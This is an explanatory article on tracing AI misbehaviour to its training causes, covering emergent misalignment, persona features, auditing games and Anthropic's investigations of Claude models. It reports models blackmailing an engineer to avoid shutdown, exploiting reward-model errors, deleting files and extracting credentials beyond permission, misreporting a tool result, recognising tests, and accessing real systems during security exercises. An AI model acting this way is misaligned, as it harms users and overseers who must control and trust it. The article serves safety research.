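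One of the seven methods mixed the quirk into the original data for a normal training stage, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise. These models were often harder to interpret than those trained on the quirk afterwards. Models that learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers were generally harder still. The quirks and models were small, but the results suggest that scores on conventional test models may be too optimistic.

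Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find, because the training may damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared 19 models from the same suite using the logit lens, which translates a network's internal activations directly into words. The lens revealed more about the planted quirks in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

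The direction of the effect can depend on the flaw. Wang and colleagues trained models to show a bias about a patient's gender, age or race in medical questions, and had an agent audit 163 of them. Among models with the race bias, the activations revealed more about the bias when the model had better medical knowledge. Among models with the gender bias, they revealed less when the model had kept more of its chat quality. These correlations make it hard to correct a tool's score for the test's artificiality, though they don't establish that the damage itself changed the results.

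Another approach is to try the same method on planted and natural flaws, as researchers have begun to do with tools that read activations. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did this with a method based on how readily a model learns. They train it on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while updating only a small fraction, p, of the trainable weights, and compare the result with updating all of them:

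R = (behaviour score after training a fraction p) / (behaviour score after training all)

A model that already has a behaviour should need fewer weights to learn to show it openly, which gives a higher R. The method separated seven AuditBench models from an unmodified one. It also worked on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code, a behaviour nobody planted. With 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for these false claims and 0.00 for two behaviours that an extensive earlier search had not found in the model. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. An auditor also has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it, and a high R does not explain where the behaviour came from.

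### The auditing game against the five checks

*Reproduction* was straightforward because the auditors could ask for as many recipes as they liked, and the researchers who built the model had already tested it on errors left out of its training.

The main alternative explanation was that the model had learned a collection of unrelated habits. The held-out errors are strong evidence against this, but the model's builders ran that test, not the auditors. The auditors relied mainly on the match between the documents and the behaviours. In an ordinary investigation, a matching document would be a strong lead that still needed an experiment to confirm it.

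Switching the reward-model features off and on carries out the removal and restoration parts of the *causal test*. It links the model's knowledge of the supposed errors to a specific behaviour, which finding the documents alone could not do.

The game goes further on *origin* than any of the earlier cases, because three teams traced the behaviour to particular training data. The documents alone did not make the model exploit the errors; it did so only after the second stage of training rewarded it. Without the documents, that stage would probably have produced 47 unconnected habits. Both stages were therefore necessary for the general objective, which fits IEC's point that an event normally has more than one root cause. The scoring required teams to explain the role of reward-model errors, but not to reconstruct both stages.

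Nobody tested *recurrence*, because the game ended when the teams named the cause. A direct test would repeat the training without the documents and check whether the model still exploited any of the five held-out errors. It would also show whether the 47 reinforced behaviours persisted independently, in which case removing the documents would not be enough to repair the model.

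## Broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad advice

Anthropic's auditors were looking for a flaw that their colleagues had built deliberately, but models can also pick up broad flaws that nobody designed. A chat model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as wrong health advice, may start to misbehave in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 after training GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, to write code with hidden security holes. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

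In these experiments, researchers know from the start which training data triggered the misbehaviour, but not why training on bad code or health advice changes the model's answers to questions on other subjects.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for that explanation inside GPT-4o. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave every question right and wrong answers. Training on the wrong answers in any field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but training on the right ones did not. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), gives an example in which a user asks for ten ways to make money quickly. A model trained on bad car-maintenance advice begins its list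 with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

The researchers measured misalignment as the percentage of answers to 44 open-ended prompts that a second model classified as malicious or as promoting illegal or unethical acts. They saw the same effect when they rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers. A reward carries far less information than thousands of written examples, so they suspected training was using something already in the model.

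To find it, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the base model, which is GPT-4o before any chat training. They ran the 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after the bad training and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. Finally, they adjusted each feature's steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten strongest.

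The most powerful of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", activates on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as wartime airmen joking about the people they had shot at. In chats, it activates on prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm. Steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it answer like a comic-book villain, and steering the retrained models away from it reduced their misalignment. OpenAI notes that steering away almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

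The feature's rise also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. When the researchers trained models on a mix of right and wrong answers, the feature rose noticeably at 5% wrong answers, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score first rose when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were wrong.

Wang and colleagues describe this as a relatively straightforward case because they already knew which behaviour to look for, a grader could recognise it easily, and the retraining was brief. They tested how much the search depended on the prompts that revealed the misbehaviour by ranking features using only the training data. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th, and three sarcasm features were also in the top 100. An investigator who read the top of that list might have become suspicious before seeing any bad answers.

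Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme had independently begun similar work on two small open models. In *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025), they report that ablating ten features at one layer considerably reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it. They were surprised to find that the ten features also rose substantially in the Llama model after training on good medical advice. A rise in a feature with an alarming label is therefore not enough for a diagnosis.

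### Attribution on paired answers

Ranking features by how much they change has two drawbacks. The features that change most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour, and the method needs two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, avoid both by working with a single model. They give it the same prompt repeatedly until they have one answer with the fault and one without. They then compute an attribution score for each feature and each answer:

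δ(i,t) = −(g_t · d_i) × ((a_t − ā) · d_i)

a_t is the list of activations at token t of the prompt, ā is their average over many prompts, and d_i is the direction of feature i. The loss L is higher when the model gives the answer a lower probability, and g_t is the gradient of L with respect to a_t. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The formula estimates how much L would rise if the feature were set to its average value, so a high score means the feature made the answer more likely.

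Suppose a feature is 3 above its average, and the gradient along its direction is −0.5 for the bad answer and 0.2 for the good one. Its scores are 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for the bad answer and −0.2 × 3 = −0.6 for the good one. The difference is 2.1, so the feature favours the bad answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average this difference over all prompt tokens and many pairs of answers, then rank the features by the result.

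Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations in the formula are identical and only the gradients differ. This removes much of what the answers share, such as their topic, from the score. The score also excludes feature activity that begins only after the model starts writing. It estimates what made bad answers likely, but can't explain why the model gave the bad answer on one occasion and the good one on another, because that depends on random sampling.

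The first case study used 35 pairs of answers and a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. The second used 148 pairs and a model that sometimes wrongly endorsed a user's beliefs. In both, the researchers steered the model with the 100 features that ranked highest by attribution and the 100 that had changed most compared with a separate, well-behaved model. More of the attribution features could push a model towards or away from the fault, and their average effect was larger.

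The same feature ranked first in both studies. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it "provocative" because it responds to long, emotionally charged political argument and steering with it produces violent or extreme rhetoric. Steering towards it increased misalignment by 53% and undue validation by 40%, more than any other feature they tested. They don't say whether these are percentage points. The first figure almost certainly is, because the model they steered towards misalignment had shown no misaligned behaviour, and a relative increase from zero would still be zero. The second is probably in points too, since Wang and colleagues had plotted absolute changes in the same kind of chart.

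Finding one feature behind two such different faults could mean that they share a cause, or that inflammatory language makes many kinds of bad answer more likely, whatever their cause. The attribution scores and the results of steering the faulty models are better evidence about which explanation is right than the large effects, which come from steering models without the fault.

Training on bad advice also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published the same month, examines those whose activation fell most. The feature that fell most is normally most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply, and is associated with clear, neutral, practical advice. Strengthening it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. No other feature restored good behaviour without making the answers less coherent.

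The reverse test was less successful: when the researchers suppressed the features that best restored good behaviour in the original model, many caused little misalignment. OpenAI interprets these features as protective. In engineering terms, their loss looks more like a contributing factor than a cause, although restoring them is an unusually clean repair.

### Whether the cure needed the diagnosis

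The simplest fix in Wang and colleagues' study required no knowledge of these features, including the toxic persona. They trained the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code on secure code, and after 120 examples its misalignment score was practically zero. Similarly brief training on correct health advice instead left the score at 0.5%.

This cure may be incomplete. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to normal after five times as much training. The toxic persona feature fell after the training on health advice but stayed above its original level.

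Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found misbehaviour that the usual questions miss. They trained misaligned GPT-4o models on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, after which the models passed the standard test almost perfectly. When they added an instruction to format each answer as a Python string, which resembled the original coding data, misaligned answers rose to 0.41%, still rare but about ten times the rate without the instruction. The instruction had a much larger effect on models trained on a mix of good and bad data from the start. With 20% insecure code and 80% benign chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard test and 22.3% of the time with the coding instruction.

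Differences between the good and bad datasets can also make a cure look faster than it is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to cure the model, and another round of risky advice did not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They did not test GPT-4o, so Wang and colleagues' result may still hold, but it needs checking with answers of matched length.

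### Acting on the located cause during training

If bad data causes harm by strengthening a particular direction in the activations, developers could block that direction while the model trains. Casademunt and colleagues introduced a method of this kind in 2025, called concept ablation fine-tuning. At each step of training they remove the part of the activations h that lies along an unwanted direction d of length 1:

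h ← h − (h · d)d

Training then has to fit the data without using d. Afterwards the developer switches the ablation off. SHIFT's optional retraining step, with gender features ablated, works on the same principle. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) summarises the results for insecure code as a roughly tenfold reduction in misalignment in a 32-billion-weight Qwen coding model and a sixfold reduction in a Mistral model.

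Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured the effects of a similar intervention on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful, and used the differences in activations to define a small set of persona directions. Blocking these directions throughout training on bad advice lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.

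But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. The intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character, rather than only preventing bad behaviour from spreading from one subject to others. Training on benign data still worked normally with the directions blocked.

Blocking the same directions was much less effective when done only after training. It removed about a third of the misalignment, and three attempts to edit the directions out of the finished model's weights failed.

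Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, work in a less obvious way. The vector for a trait such as "evil" is the average activation when the model answers under an instruction to be evil, minus the average when it answers under an instruction to be helpful. During training, the developer adds the vector to the activations:

h̃ = h + α · e

Here e is the vector and α sets its strength. Steering with e deliberately makes the model behave worse during training. Because the steering already supplies the trait that would help fit the bad data, the weights don't need to change to produce it. The trait then disappears when the steering stops.

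Inoculation prompting applies this idea without looking inside the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and left it out after training. This substantially reduced emergent misalignment in three settings.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared persona vectors with this and other simple remedies. They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on four datasets of bad answers, covering code, law, medicine and security. The table gives the average percentage across the datasets, with a single run for each.

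| Remedy during training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained field | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| Penalty for departing from the original model | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| 5% benign examples, chosen at random | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
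| 5% benign examples, chosen by comparing models | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

Kaczér and colleagues want a remedy that doesn't interfere with what the model learns in the trained field, because a company that lets customers train its models doesn't want to stop them from teaching unusual behaviour. By that standard, the method in the last row is best. It uses examples that misaligned models predict much less well than an aligned model does, and it needs no features or vectors. A developer who also wants to prevent the bad medical advice might prefer the persona vector.

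The persona vector failed badly in one test. Kaczér and colleagues rewarded a smaller Qwen model for solving mathematics problems, which normally raised its accuracy from 66% to 91%. When they added the evil vector at moderate strength, accuracy fell to 38%. An inoculation prompt did no harm. The model learns from its own attempts in this kind of training, so the vector probably left it little to learn from by making those attempts worse.

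Steering in the opposite direction, away from the persona, can increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt did this to two Qwen models while training them on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in the larger model and from 24% to 50% in the smaller one, while steering in random directions caused no increase. This fits the reasoning behind persona vectors, since training had to push harder towards the persona to offset the steering. A developer who correctly identified the feature and took the obvious step of suppressing it during training could therefore have made the model more misaligned.

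The most careful use of located features so far is in Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*. They selected 20 SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They then added a penalty to the normal training loss:

total loss = training loss + λ × Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

For each feature that misalignment strengthens, z is its activation in the model being trained and z₀ is its activation in the original model. A mirror-image term covers features that misalignment weakens. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the harmful direction.

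The method cut misalignment by 93% across six kinds of bad advice. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the trained task fell by 4% in relative terms. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had found the features using only financial advice, but penalising them also worked in the other fields. Penalising random features, or those that had changed most, worked only partly or not at all. The method gave a better balance of safety and task performance than inoculation prompts, persona vectors and a penalty on departing from the original model. The comparison did not include mixing benign data into the training set, which did best in Kaczér and colleagues' tests.

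### A link in the middle of the chain

Misalignment gradually returned in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's models with longer training on the same bad advice, even under strong penalties. Freezing all the later layers did not prevent this. When the researchers repeated their search on a relapsed model, they found new features at the same layer that could also control misalignment. Penalising these along with the original 20 kept the rate of misalignment lower. Training on the bad advice still favoured misalignment, which apparently returned through features that the original penalty did not cover.

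A persona feature is therefore better described as an intermediate step than as a root cause. It already exists in the original, well-behaved model, where it presumably helps represent unpleasant characters in novels and news reports. Training on the bad advice changes how active it is when the model answers as the assistant.

Wang and colleagues have some evidence of why bad advice has this effect. They steered the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona and measured how well it then predicted each training dataset. Prediction improved for every set of wrong advice and got worse for almost every set of right advice. Adopting this persona is an easy way for the model to fit bad answers, so training, which reinforces anything that improves prediction, strengthens the persona's feature. The misbehaviour is broad because the persona behaves badly on every subject.

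The bad data comes earlier in the causal chain. Removing it prevents the failure, but it isn't enough to cause the failure by itself either. Betley and colleagues found that training on the same insecure code did little harm when the user in the training examples had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The training method matters too. Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on insecure code, and 3.4% of its answers were misaligned when they trained only small matrices added to the network, compared with 0.3% when they updated all the weights.

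Under IEC's stopping rule, a developer who chooses the training data should treat the data as the root cause and correct it. A company whose customers pay to train its models may have no control over the customers' data, so it could reasonably stop its analysis at the persona feature.

### Emergent misalignment against the five checks

Many groups have reproduced emergent misalignment in models from several companies, but the rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on how they measure it. Nadaf points out that Betley and colleagues found 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that results change with the judge and the scoring thresholds, and that damage to a model's general abilities can look like misalignment.

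That damage is the main alternative explanation, so Wang and colleagues resampled incoherent answers and read a selection of the misaligned ones. They also found that training on some human-written datasets, including harmless ones, produced answers that the grader marked as misaligned, but these came with incoherence and hardly activated the toxic persona feature. The feature therefore helped to distinguish two problems that would have looked similar from their scores alone.

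The *causal test* is more complete than in any of the earlier cases except perhaps the auditing game. Several groups have induced misalignment by adding a persona direction and reduced it by removing that direction, with random directions as a control. Nadaf's control has a familiar weakness, because the random directions matched the persona directions in number but not in how much of the model's activity they carried. In finished models, removing the persona direction also leaves part of the behaviour, which other features or routes seem to sustain.

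The experimenters knew where the misbehaviour came from because they had chosen the bad data. Comparing features could alert a developer who had used such data unknowingly. The origin of the feature itself is less certain. Wang and colleagues found it with an SAE trained on the base model, so it predates chat training, but the passages that activate it most did not necessarily create it.

The simple remedies are weakest at preventing *recurrence*, because a coding instruction could bring some of the misbehaviour back. Inoculation prompts have a similar problem. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained with one could become misaligned when given harmless instructions, including a request to be honest. Blocking located features works well in short training runs but less well in long ones. A fair comparison would test every remedy with prompts that resemble the original bad data.

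## Odd behaviour in Claude models traced back to training

Commercial models learn from many datasets and many kinds of reward, so when one behaves oddly, its developers can't start from a single likely cause, such as a file of bad health advice. Anthropic has published several attempts to trace odd behaviour in its Claude models to a cause in their training. Most relied on evidence from inside the model, but an investigation of blackmail used training experiments.

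### A wrong answer that kept coming back

While training Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic noticed that the model's reasoning sometimes switched back and forth between two answers, a behaviour the company calls "answer thrashing". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on its abilities and safety tests, gives an example in which the model has to find the area of a triangle. The model repeatedly calculates 24 and then writes 48. It writes in its reasoning that it keeps writing 48 by accident and that a demon has possessed it, and it gives 48 as its final answer.

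The behaviour often occurred on problems where the answer key used to assign rewards was wrong. In one problem, the area of a triangle was 24, but training had rewarded 48. This would have strengthened whatever made the model write 48 on this problem, while its ability to do the calculation still led to 24.

Two internal tools supported this explanation. The first, an attribution graph, estimates how features influence one another and the output, so researchers can trace an answer back through the network. Anthropic traced the "48" in the model's answer back to a feature that promotes "48" and was already active while the model read the problem. The second tool turns activations into written descriptions, and its description for one token of the problem included the phrase "the standard answer is 48". The wrong answer was apparently present before the calculation began, as one would expect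 if the model had memorised it.

Features related to panic and frustration were also active in some of these episodes, but they are unlikely to be the cause. The panic feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning that showed no distress. In a later model, Anthropic averaged across 40 cases of thrashing and found that activity along directions for negative emotions rose when the model first wrote the wrong word and fell once it recovered. This suggests the activity was a reaction to the error.

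That later model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* for the model, published in April 2026, revises the explanation. Thrashing also occurred over details such as variable names in code, where a wrong answer key is an unlikely cause. Anthropic now thinks that memorised sequences in general can cause thrashing. A wrong label would be just one way for a model to memorise something that conflicts with its reasoning.

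Thrashing appeared in roughly 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6's. Anthropic does not attribute the fall to corrected labels, and the two models differ in many other ways. Neither system card reports a run in which researchers corrected the labels and retrained the model. Researchers could run a small version of that experiment by training two copies of a model on the same problems, one with wrong labels and one with correct labels, and comparing how often each copy thrashed.

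### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a distressed user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m., and the model replied in Russian. It still replied in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests that the word "vodka" did not cause the switch.

The internal evidence also suggested that the mention of vodka did not cause the switch to Russian, because an SAE feature for Russia became active several words earlier. At about the same point, the written descriptions of the activations described the message as "likely translated from Russian". Anthropic examined five such conversations, which ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions referred to the eventual language long before the model used it, and seldom to any other foreign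 language.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a Claude model that seemed to fix on a user's supposed native language from cues too weak to justify it. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had been left in the original language. To predict such a response, a model has to guess the original language from traces left in the translation, so these examples would teach it to look for such traces. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

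Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, states that the faulty training examples caused the model to switch languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write only that the examples corroborated their hypothesis, which is closer to what the evidence supports. The examples are good circumstantial evidence because the researchers predicted an unusual kind of error before finding it. But they don't report how common the faulty examples were, or whether a model trained without them still switched languages.

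The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could run this stage of training from the same snapshot of the model, once with the faulty examples and once without them. As a control, a third run could instead leave out an equal number of sound examples in the same languages.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

The written descriptions in both cases came from a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. The Opus 4.6 system card uses an earlier name for it, "activation oracle". Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is ordinary text.

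It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a list of activations h, inserted into a fixed prompt where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only z and produces a list of numbers ĥ. Training tries to make ĥ match h by reducing the average error:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns directly from the difference between ĥ and h. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

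FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation over many texts. If guessing h̄ every time gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions still miss part of what the activations contain.

This objective does not require a description to be true, or even readable. When the researchers started from unmodified copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. They therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, then trained both copies on these guesses before the main training. This step alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

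An NLA's verbaliser is a full language model, so it can add plausible details that the activation doesn't contain. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. A false detail may even help the reconstructor if it concerns the right subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false claims related to the text harmed reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, though less than deleting true claims.

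The descriptions a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces also depend on its initial guesses, and good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. In a test on a small Qwen model, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* found that an NLA started from implausible statements could reconstruct activations nearly as well as one started from plausible statements, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

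Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for their themes, giving more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, and checking them with another method. They tested the first two rules on claims about the input text, which anyone can check against the text. Investigators usually need claims about the model's internal reasoning, which are harder to check.

In another case, researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features for deception were active in the transcript, so the researchers considered whether the model was deliberately misleading the user.

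An attribution graph suggested a more innocent explanation. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and its answer drew more on this result than on the tool's output. The deception features became active only after it gave the false report, so they probably reflected the mismatch rather than causing it. If the investigators had stopped at the feature labels, they might have looked for training data that rewarded lying.

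### Destructive actions in Mythos Preview

When early versions of Mythos Preview worked as coding agents, they sometimes deleted files without being asked, overwrote another developer's work or changed a live database in response to a question. To study this, Anthropic took transcripts of its staff using the model, cut them off just before the destructive action and resampled what came next.

The researchers then steered the model with directions for emotions and personality traits. They had derived the emotion directions from stories about characters feeling those emotions. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect. Anthropic suggests that the positive directions push the model to act immediately, while the others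 make it stop and consider the risks.

The unsteered transcripts fitted this pattern. Directions for positive emotions were more active before destructive actions than before the model paused to think, while directions for negative emotions and careful traits were less active. This suggests that these directions also influence the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

Another experiment shows how easily steering can mislead. Mythos Preview had to submit a code change with a digital signature but lacked the credentials, so it searched for them and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active as it did so. Strengthening or weakening that feature reduced the searching, so testing only the first could have suggested that the feature restrains bad behaviour. When the feature was weakened, the model pursued the task by ordinary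 means and didn't consider the risky method, whereas strengthening it made the model recognise the danger and refuse more often. Anthropic concludes that the feature represents both the forbidden action and its wrongness, so its effect depends on how strongly it is active.

To find out whether later training had created these tendencies, Anthropic cut transcripts off before various kinds of misbehaviour and had two models continue them. One was the pretrained model, which had learned only to predict text, and the other was the finished model. The finished model cheated on tasks and behaved overeagerly more often. It acted destructively and deceptively modestly less often, which suggests that later training had not created those two tendencies from nothing. The comparison is imperfect because a trained model that was about to misbehave had written the transcripts, so they may already have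 contained hints of the misbehaviour for the pretrained model to pick up.

Anthropic had little success in explaining these changes through internal features. A feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training, so a rise in its activation had no stable meaning. In some cases, researchers had more success with the much simpler method of searching the training data for phrases and commands from the bad transcripts. They found examples that had reinforced closely related behaviour. Anthropic believes the final model acts destructively much less often, but the system card does not connect this improvement to removing those examples.

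### Where the blackmail came from

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated a failure by changing the training and measuring the result, without looking inside the model. The failure appeared in a fictional test scenario where a model learns from company emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's shorter version of the study, *Teaching Claude why*.

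Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the behaviour. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have rewarded it by accident. Other training, such as that for technical skills, might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about hostile AI. They now believe the gap was largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, whereas in the blackmail test the model acts through software tools.

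Two results support this view. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were further from the character it had been trained to play. In a scaled-down run of the later training on a smaller model, misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, whereas it should have risen if the safety rewards had been encouraging blackmail. But that run used mostly alignment data, so it is weak evidence about side effects from training in technical skills.

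The researchers also tried to fill the gap. When they added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions to existing safety exercises, misbehaviour fell somewhat faster during training, although the model never needed the tools. In another experiment, they gave a pretrained model fictional stories about well-behaved AI before its chat training. This also reduced misbehaviour, although the stories were not about blackmail. A larger set of stories, combined with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), cut blackmail from 65% to 19%.

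These remedies don't establish where the blackmail came from, since good stories might reduce it whatever the cause. The exercises with added tools come closest to a direct test because they supply part of what was supposedly missing, but their effect was small. Repeating the original training with the gap filled, and separately without the suspect technical exercises, would provide stronger evidence. Testing the role of science fiction would require repeating the pretraining without those stories, which would be very expensive for a large model.

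The study is more conclusive about which repairs work. The table shows the average misbehaviour rate across three tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar tests in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of tests, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
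| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice data was much less like the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. It still matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. The data's quality mattered a great deal, as misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

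Kutasov and colleagues think training a model on near-copies of the test is likely to fix the symptom but leave the underlying problem. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained this way.

Anthropic's standard procedure is now to propose a root cause, test it by experiment, look for a remedy that works on tests unlike the training data, and then apply that remedy to a large training run while watching for side effects. If researchers suspect a particular training exercise, for example, they train with and without it. The studies of thrashing, language switching and destructive actions report no such comparison. Internal evidence can help researchers identify which data to suspect, as it did with the mistranslated examples, but they must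 change the training to show that the data was responsible.

### The Claude cases against the five checks

The blackmail tests and the resampled coding transcripts are strongest on *reproduction*, because both give a failure rate that researchers can measure again after a change. The language-switching study is based on five conversations, and the attribution graph for thrashing is based on one.

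Anthropic's researchers took alternative explanations seriously. They replaced the vodka, rejected deliberate deception as the source of the false tool report, and broadened their explanation of thrashing when new cases didn't fit. They did not fully rule out that technical training contributed to the blackmail.

The destructive-action study included the most thorough *causal test*, with steering in both directions. In the thrashing case, an obvious step would have been to ablate the feature that promotes "48" and see whether the model then answered 24. The system card reports no such experiment, and an attribution graph only estimates the result.

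Language switching has the most specific explanation of its origin, because the researchers found a particular defect in the data that would account for the behaviour. The explanation in the blackmail study is broader and has better experimental support. Neither study shows that correcting the supposed cause alone eliminates the failure.

Only the blackmail study thoroughly tested whether the behaviour recurred. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. But Haiku 4.5 had been trained on similar scenarios, and newer models may behave well partly because they recognise the test. When researchers used steering to suppress that recognition in Opus 4.6, its misbehaviour stayed near zero, which is reassuring. However, NLA descriptions still showed signs of recognition in many of the steered runs, so the test can't establish what the model would do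 if it believed the situation was real.

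## Four security incidents with Claude models

The blackmail scenario was fictional, but four Claude models have acted on real systems, mostly while writing that the systems were simulated or part of an exercise. These incidents came to light in 2026, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company investigated their causes.

The models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises that an outside partner had built. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models were an early version of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, an internal research model and Mythos 5, whose conduct worried Anthropic most.

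The configuration error let the models reach real systems, but it does not explain why they continued as signs accumulated that the systems were real. Most of the investigation concerned that question.

### The first account and its revision

Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed an incident. It found three of the four incidents the next day and published an account a week later. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure (the harness is the software that runs a test). The models had written in their reasoning that the systems were part of the exercise, so Anthropic concluded that they had acted on a false but arguably reasonable belief. It added that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever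 it believed.

This explanation relied heavily on the models' own statements. A model's written reasoning may leave out or misstate what influenced its actions.

By September, Anthropic had changed its diagnosis. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said they believed. Its new diagnosis was biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

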